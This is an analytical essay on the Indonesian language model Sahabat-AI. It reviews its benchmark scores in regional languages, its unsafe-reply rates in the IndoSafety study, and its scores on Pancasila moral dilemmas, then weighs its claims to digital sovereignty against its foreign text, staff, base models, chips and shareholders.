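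Aji and Cohn also write that Gemini's lead over open models is not that large. In casual Javanese, it led Sahabat-AI by 12 points on cause and effect and by 10 or 11 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In casual Madurese, the lead on that second task was 17 points. The real gap is probably larger, because Aji and Cohn report each model's best result over several prompts, and on multiple-choice tasks they could also check which answer an open model gave the highest probability. Those probabilities are not available for Gemini, so it had fewer chances at a good score.

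In Javanese, Sahabat-AI did worse in formal Krama than in casual Ngoko on all six tasks, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Aji and Cohn attribute this to the scarcity of written Krama. Their tables show exceptions to their statement that every model did worse in Krama on every task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, did slightly better in Krama on three tasks. Scores in Sundanese and Madurese show no consistent pattern by register. For instance, Sahabat-AI scored 83.2 when translating formal Sundanese and 75.4 when translating casual Sundanese.

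The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how well the models handle it. They do well with Musi and Banjar, though both have far fewer speakers than Sundanese, and struggle with Buginese, Batak Toba, Gorontalo and Makasar. Telling a model that a language resembles Indonesian generally made results worse. Aji and Cohn suspect the cause is false friends, words that look the same in two languages but mean different things.

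Their test items each use one language, but many Indonesians mix several. *PingPong* (2026) includes a test on summarising conversations that mix Javanese, Indonesian and English, where local training brought little measurable advantage. With no worked examples, Sahabat-AI scored 36.5 on word overlap with a reference summary, and two Qwen2.5 models from China scored about 35. On overlap of short character sequences, the Qwen model with only 3 billion weights scored 43.4, ahead of Sahabat-AI at 42.0.

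### Unsafe answers

A model can get better at understanding a language and still become less safe to use in it. In *IndoSafety*, a team from Universitas Indonesia and MBZUAI wrote or adapted 2,514 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Some concern general dangers such as crime and false medical information, and others are specific to Indonesia. A reply also counts as unsafe if it insults a local belief, presents the supernatural as scientific fact or supports a region's separation from the country. The team put 500 of the prompts into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, had native speakers correct the translations, and tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to those 500 prompts for some of the models.

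| | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| Sailor2 8B after safety tuning | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

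In formal Indonesian, Sahabat-AI gave about three times as many unsafe replies as Gemma 2. GoTo had warned that the model was not aligned for safety, and its training probably weakened the safeguards Google had built into Gemma 2. The rate was higher in Sundanese, at more than a third of replies. Between 25% and 45% of its replies on specifically Indonesian topics were unsafe, although a local model might be expected to do best on these.

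The last row of the table suggests that a little extra training can fix most of this. The team took the 2,014 prompts it had not used in the five-variety test, had GPT-4o write a safe reply to each, and trained Sailor2 on them with LoRA. Unsafe replies fell by between 75% and 83% in the four varieties, although every training example was in formal Indonesian. Scores on six ordinary Indonesian tests changed by less than one point. The team did not try this on Sahabat-AI, but it would probably help there too.

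GPT-4o also judged which replies were unsafe, so the tuned Sailor2 had learned to imitate its judge's style. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, which may have made the test easier. The team did not check whether the tuned model had started refusing harmless requests. The judging was also strict in certain categories, where a reply counted as unsafe if it dealt with a topic better left to a doctor or lawyer. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but strict judging alone would not explain why Sahabat-AI did so much worse than Gemma 2 on the same questions.

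### Dilemmas without right answers

In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose as Indonesians do when no answer is clearly right, whereas safety tests assume that some answers are wrong. Pancasila is Indonesia's state ideology, with five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. The team collected 279,362 headlines published in 2024 by the news site Kompas, removed near-duplicates and used GPT-4o to pick out stories that contained a dilemma. GPT-4o then turned each story into a short scenario with four possible actions. Two native speakers checked the results, leaving 1,834 dilemmas. The team recruited 185 Indonesians, aged 18 to 64 and from 17 ethnic groups, and had five of them answer each question.

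A model's score on a question is the share of those five people who chose the same answer as the model. If three people chose A, one chose B and one chose C, a model gets 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B or C, and 0 for D. A model can score 1 only if all five people agree. Supryadi and colleagues calculate that always choosing the most popular answer would give an average of 0.616, and random guessing 0.25.

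According to the paper's abstract, all 50 models scored below 0.5, and the paper later describes the results as "substantial misalignment". But its table has many scores just above 0.5. The highest, GPT-5.4's 0.515, is 84% of the possible maximum. The paper's measure of agreement between respondents implies that any two people chose the same answer only about 40% of the time. A typical respondent, scored against the others in the same way, would therefore get about 0.4. Most of the models scored higher than that, so although they fall short of the maximum, they predict the respondents' choices better than a typical respondent would.

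The team tried two prompts, one asking the model to answer as an Indonesian who follows Pancasila and one giving only the question.

| | Pancasila prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4785 | 0.4838 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 0.4911 | 0.4846 |
| Sahabat-AI 9B | 0.4864 | 0.4902 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5077 | 0.5133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5039 | 0.4247 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5031 | 0.5154 |

Supryadi and colleagues conclude that regional training consistently improves alignment with local values, but the improvement from Gemma 2 to Sahabat-AI is only 0.008 with one prompt and 0.006 with the other, which could easily be chance. Sahabat-AI is only 0.025 behind GPT-5.4 with the plain prompt, although it is far smaller and about a year and a half older. Either these choices depend little on a model's general ability, or five votes per question are too few to show the difference.

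In another experiment, the team removed the four options and let the models write their own solutions. Most models proposed cooperation in more than 75% of cases, while people's choices were more varied. Sahabat-AI came closer to the human pattern because it more often avoided a conflict or took a side. The comparison is uneven because the people had to pick from four prepared options, which usually represented four different approaches. They might have proposed cooperation far more often if they had been free to write their own solutions.

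### The newest general models

All of these outside tests used the 9B Sahabat-AI model from 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since then. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. It left out Sahabat-AI but included two generations of SEA-LION and the Gemma models they were built on. The figures below are the average percentages of correct answers for eight languages with little digital text, including Javanese and Sundanese but also Burmese, Khmer and Lao.

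| | School mathematics | Science questions from IndoMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 |

Regional training raised Gemma 2's mathematics score by nine points and Gemma 3's by almost nothing. Han and colleagues nevertheless call regional training "a vital strategy". Their results suggest that its benefit shrinks as base models improve, at least for reasoning. The benefit may last longer for local culture, where Sahabat-AI had its clearest lead over Gemma 2, because mathematics and science depend little on cultural knowledge.

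General models have also become strong at simpler tasks in local languages. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested six Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on classifying sentiment and emotion in text from NusaX and NusaWrites. Five of the six were 4 to 14 points more accurate than Jev, a cheap commercial classifier. On the NusaX reviews, Jev roughly matched versions of IndoBERT and XLM-R that the team had trained for the task. General models can also work in languages their makers do not advertise. In an example from *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 did not include Balinese in its list of supported languages but then translated a Balinese sentence correctly.

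None of this shows how GoTo's larger models would compare. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), a test of Indonesian cultural knowledge, compares GPT-5 with two older regional models, Merak and SeaLLM. A search found no comparison of the 70B or 27B model with current frontier models in Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese or Batak Toba, though one may exist. The outside tests of the 9B model also provide little evidence of how well it writes in local languages. LoraxBench, for example, tests whether a model understands Krama, but not whether it would use Krama when talking to an elder.

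## Sahabat-AI and the case for language sovereignty

Indosat and GoTo promote Sahabat-AI as a step towards Indonesia's digital sovereignty as well as a better model for its languages. They describe it in their launch statement as "Created by Indonesians, for Indonesians", but much of the text, staff, computing and money behind it came from abroad. How much that matters depends on what Indonesia could still do if a foreign supplier withdrew.

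### From Indosat's plan to GoTo's newest model

Indosat announced in March 2024 that it was building a language model with the Indian consultancy Tech Mahindra. Lim (2024), in *Indonesia’s second-largest telecoms company wants to launch its own local language AI*, reports that the company first suggested a launch by July, then blamed work on a "major platform" for the delay. GoTo was a co-founder by the launch on 14 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Indonesia's minister for state-owned companies spoke at the event.

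In its launch statement, GoTo (2024) lists six partners that "will also contribute": the media groups Kompas and Republika, and four universities (Universitas Indonesia, Institut Teknologi Bandung, Gadjah Mada University and Bogor's agricultural institute). In the model card for the first 9B model, GoTo thanks the same partners for helping to train it, but does not mention either media group in the list of training text. The only news sources named there are Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, and Global Voices, an international network of volunteer writers. Kompas and Republika may have supplied articles for instruction tuning or for later models. The universities' role is clearer in the card for the 70B model, where GoTo credits university contributors.

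The 70B model came with a public chat service in June 2025, available on a website and in GoTo's payment app, GoPay. Since then the two founders have made separate announcements. In August 2026 Indosat launched a computing venture called Zankore, which, according to Antara News' *AI Factory strengthens Indonesia's position as regional AI hub* (2026), will develop Sahabat-AI. Two months later GoTo presented a 27B model, which both The Jakarta Post and Prayoga credit to GoTo. It is unclear whether Indosat had any part in that model, or whether GoTo has any part in Zankore's plans.

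### Who uses it

The best documented use of Sahabat-AI is in search on GoFood, GoTo's own food delivery service. Customers type the same dish in many ways, and keyword matching alone misses some of them. DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI* reports that GoTo uses the model to interpret these searches and that more of them now end in an order, but it gives no figures.

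By June 2025 developers had downloaded the models more than 35,000 times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a developer may download a model repeatedly or serve thousands of people from a single copy. At one point the page for the 9B base model showed 82 downloads in the previous month, though most developers would choose the instruction-tuned version. Neither company appears to have published the number of people who use the chat service. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said in April 2026 that the company had not tried to build up daily or monthly users (Gordon, 2026, *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*).

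Government use is harder to confirm. Patrick Walujo, GoTo's chief executive at the launch, said that Sahabat-AI would help ministries build tools for citizens. Liputan6's *Demi Kedaulatan Data, Bappenas Pakai AI Internal untuk Perencanaan* (2026) reports that the national planning ministry, Bappenas, runs an internal language model to keep government data safe, but nothing links that model to Sahabat-AI. There is also no confirmed link between Sahabat-AI and Deka LLM, a platform for companies launched in November 2026 by Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta. *Perkuat Kedaulatan Ekosistem AI Nasional, Lintasarta Hadirkan Deka LLM* (Suheriadi, 2026) says the platform offers "various" models but does not name them. Sahabat-AI may well be one of them, since it and Deka LLM both belong to the Indosat group, but the platform probably includes foreign models too.

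### Four arguments for a local model

Sinha's main argument, quoted in The Information's *Indonesia’s Sovereign AI Play*, is that relying only on American or Chinese models means "it will have bias—100%". A model trained mostly on English text will plausibly know less about Indonesia and make foreign assumptions. But Sahabat-AI started as a Google or Meta model and presumably kept many of that model's assumptions. On the Pancasila dilemmas, it matched Indonesians' choices barely better than Gemma 2. Its clearest gain was in knowledge of local culture, so the case for local training is stronger on knowledge than on values.

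A second argument is that foreign developers will neglect Indonesia's local languages. Sinha told Lim in 2024 that a local model would help preserve them, and Walujo spoke of gaps that global models had left. Pak-Sun Ting, who co-founded a company that makes a Cantonese model, told Gordon more practically that banks and governments cannot use a model that misunderstands their customers. Ting sells a similar product, but the point is reasonable and easy to test. If a general model understands those customers just as well, this is no longer a reason to build a separate one.

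The third concerns data. Indosat says it keeps all the data and chips behind the chat service in Indonesia, unless customers run the model on their own servers (Lim, 2025, *Indonesia's Indosat and Goto unveil a new 'sovereign AI'*). This matters to a hospital or ministry that does not want to send its records abroad. However, it is an argument for local servers and open weights, since a ministry could get the same protection by running an unmodified Gemma model in Jakarta.

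Finally, supporters argue that Indonesia will gain skills and income. Sinha warns that countries without their own models and applications will become mere "consumption markets". GoTo and Indosat say they have trained more than 500 Indonesian engineers. Harian Jogja's *UGM, Indosat, dan NVIDIA Luncurkan Pusat Teknologi AI* (2026), an advertorial, describes a new AI centre that Indosat and Nvidia built with Gadjah Mada University as academic partner. These are real opportunities, though the engineers' training could have been anything from a short course to months of work on a model.

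The income has so far come from renting out chips. Indosat's AI cloud earned $28 million in 2025 and $33 million in the first half of 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). The 2025 figure was less than 1% of Indosat's revenue. Analysts expect AI to add materially to the company's profit in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest (Soenarso, 2026, *Masa Pembuktian Bisnis AI ISAT Diramal Baru Mulai 2027, Ini Indikator Kuncinya*).

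The model itself has no clear source of income. In 2024 Sinha said of Indosat's AI work, "It's not a CSR activity", meaning it had to make money. By 2026 Sinha was presenting Sahabat-AI more as a public service, and admitted that the team did not know how to make a business case for it. Sinha still expects one to emerge.

Most of these advocates work for companies that sell the models, the chips or the cloud services, and the government wants the investment. They may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check their claim of control against each thing the project depends on.

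### Text and the people who wrote it

Indonesia only partly controls the training text. AI Singapore's collection supplied nearly all the Indonesian text in GoTo's training round for the 9B model. Indonesians presumably wrote much of it, but a foreign institution selected and cleaned it. Indonesian developers could assemble a similar collection, as they did on a smaller scale with Indo4B in 2020, so this dependence is one of the easier ones to end.

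GoTo does not say in its model card whether anyone asked the writers for permission or paid them. NusaCrowd left its datasets with their owners, who can still take them down, but writers have no practical way to remove their work from a model's weights.

The chat service also gives Indosat a new source of text. Lim reported in 2025 that queries, especially those in local languages, would help the company improve its model, and that Indosat might later sell AI services to call centres or charge for a better search tool. Users would then be supplying local-language text, the project's scarcest material, unpaid. Indosat could respond that users get a free service and that anyone can download the models released so far. That defence would be much weaker if Indosat kept the queries and used them only in a paid product.

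### Foreign base models and their licences

Indonesian developers working with Sahabat-AI models must follow licence terms set by two American companies. The 9B model falls under Google's Gemma licence, which permits commercial use but bans certain purposes and lets Google restrict use that breaks its terms. Among other conditions, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of any model built on it to begin with "Llama", as the full name of GoTo's 70B model does.

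In practice, Google and Meta have limited power over the existing models. They cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer in Jakarta could keep running Sahabat-AI even if both companies stopped publishing weights. To enforce the licence, they would have to take legal action against a particular user.

A dispute would harm future models more than existing ones. The 9B model's general knowledge dates from 2024, and training it on more Indonesian text will not make it equal to a 2026 model. To keep up, GoTo and Indosat need a new foreign base model every year or two, unless someone in the region can pay to train one from scratch. They have several suppliers to choose from. Sahabat-AI has already used models from Google and Meta, and AI Singapore has also built on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. GoTo and Indosat would be left without a usable base model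 only if many more developers stopped releasing open weights.

### The people who did the training

The card for the first 9B model lists a development team of 28 people from AI Singapore, 10 from GoTo and none from Indosat. Singapore's government funds AI Singapore through its National Research Foundation, so another country's public programme provided most of the named staff for a model that its founders call Indonesian. The list does not show how much each person did, and some of AI Singapore's staff may be Indonesian.

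This would matter less if the skills moved to Indonesia afterwards. The university contributors to the 70B model are a good sign, but GoTo published too little about that model to show who planned and ran the training. Sinha accepts that skills are essential: "Without human capital, you will never become sovereign". An Indonesian team could show convincingly that the skills had moved by publishing the full training record of a new model, including its data, failed runs and the names of the people responsible.

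### Chips and American export rules

Sahabat-AI was trained and runs on Nvidia chips, and the US government decides who may buy the most advanced ones. On 16 November 2026, the US government issued an interim final rule (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026) requiring companies in Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil to apply for export licences for them (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips illegally or using them remotely in other countries' data centres.

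The rule does not ban sales to Indonesia. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they report certain information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have cloud data centres in Jakarta, so they could find it easier to bring new chips into Indonesia than Indosat, which sells "sovereign" computing, would.

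The rule also requires a data centre abroad to get American permission for its chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. This gives the United States a say in whom a data centre in Indonesia may serve.

For Sahabat-AI, the danger is small. GoTo's training round for the 9B model used 32 chips for a week, and the 70B model runs on two. Hancock reports that Indosat expected to have about 28 megawatts of AI chips by the third quarter of 2026, which is about 14,000 chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Indosat could keep adapting and running models of this size for years without buying more chips. A shortage would hurt if Indonesia wanted to train a large model from scratch, or to rent out computing on the scale Indosat now plans.

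The government wants to reduce this dependence. In Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026), the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, says sovereignty must cover everything from electricity and water to chips and applications. He also wants to use Indonesia's critical minerals, which chipmakers need, as a bargaining tool. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said in August that the country's first GPU factory would open in Cikarang, West Java, in December. It probably assembles equipment from imported chips, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hafid's ministry is also preparing a response to the American rule, Prayoga reports.

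### Data centres and their owners

Zankore would put far more computing power in Indonesia, with 200 megawatts planned at first and one gigawatt within three years. Accounts of the first stage differ. Antara News reports that construction will start in Batang, Central Java, in the first half of 2027, while Hancock reports that several existing data centre operators are due to supply the first 200 megawatts in that same half-year. Antara News cites an industry estimate of $50 million per megawatt, which would put the first stage at about $10 billion. Adapting a language model costs almost nothing by comparison. Zankore also plans to serve customers across Southeast Asia, so most of its capacity may be used for work unrelated to Indonesian languages.

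Servers in Indonesia are at least subject to Indonesian law and hard for a foreign owner to move, but foreign investors own most of the companies involved. The Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison together hold 65.6% of Indosat, and the Indonesian state holds 9.6%. Ooredoo, which is majority-owned by the Qatari government, also owns 49% of Zankore directly. Indosat, Nvidia and Nokia appear to hold the rest, according to TelecomTV's *IOH forges AI infra JV with Nvidia, Nokia and Ooredoo*, but the partners have not published their individual shares. Through Indosat, the Indonesian state therefore owns less than 5% of Zankore. Two of the venture's five directors represent Ooredoo and two represent Indosat, which Ooredoo partly owns.

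GoTo is an Indonesian company, but it too grew with foreign money. Alibaba and Japan's SoftBank were among its largest shareholders when it went public in 2022, though their stakes may have changed since.

Sahabat-AI can still be useful to Indonesia even though the two companies behind it have foreign shareholders. Those shareholders cannot take back the published weights, and the government can regulate both companies. But they have a large say in what the companies fund next, including whether to release another open model or add another language. Hafid said in December that foreign investment must bring good jobs and technology transfer, but neither would give Indonesia a vote on those decisions.

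### Could a general model do the same job?

Critics of local models can point to the free models that foreign companies now release. *Muse Glimmer* (Jumali, 2026) describes an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. It has 30 billion weights, supports more than 100 languages and runs offline on a laptop with one graphics chip. An Indonesian clinic could use such a model to keep patient data on its own machine, without the data-centre chips that Sahabat-AI's 70B version needs. But "supports" is a loose term, and a list of 100 languages could include Javanese without covering formal Krama, or omit Batak Toba altogether.

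Indosat's business gives the critics some support. The company offers Google's Gemini to its mobile customers, and Sinha has told investors that this could raise revenue per user. Indosat evidently thinks many Indonesians will be happy with a foreign model. It can sell both Gemini and Sahabat-AI, but a separate model for the national language becomes harder to justify as Gemini's Indonesian improves.

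Defenders of local models can reply that a foreign company may change its prices, drop a language or close its service for reasons that have nothing to do with Indonesia. This is a good argument for having an alternative ready, but the alternative need not be the best model. A small team that adapts each new open model might be enough.

A separate effort seems most worthwhile for local languages, but a commercial product may not reach many of them. Sahabat-AI officially covers four of more than 700. The number of speakers does not fully explain the choice, since Balinese is included but Madurese, Minangkabau and Buginese, each with at least twice as many speakers, are not. Bali and North Sumatra had university partners who could help collect data, which may have mattered more than market size. That is encouraging for other mid-sized languages with a university nearby. But a company is unlikely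 to earn back the cost of collecting text for a language with a few thousand speakers and no standard spelling.

Open weights also make it possible to adapt a model to those languages, whether or not its makers see a market there. *Lius* adapted Cendol, an academic model, to Kupang Malay. Others could do the same with Sahabat-AI, provided someone pays speakers to write and check the text.
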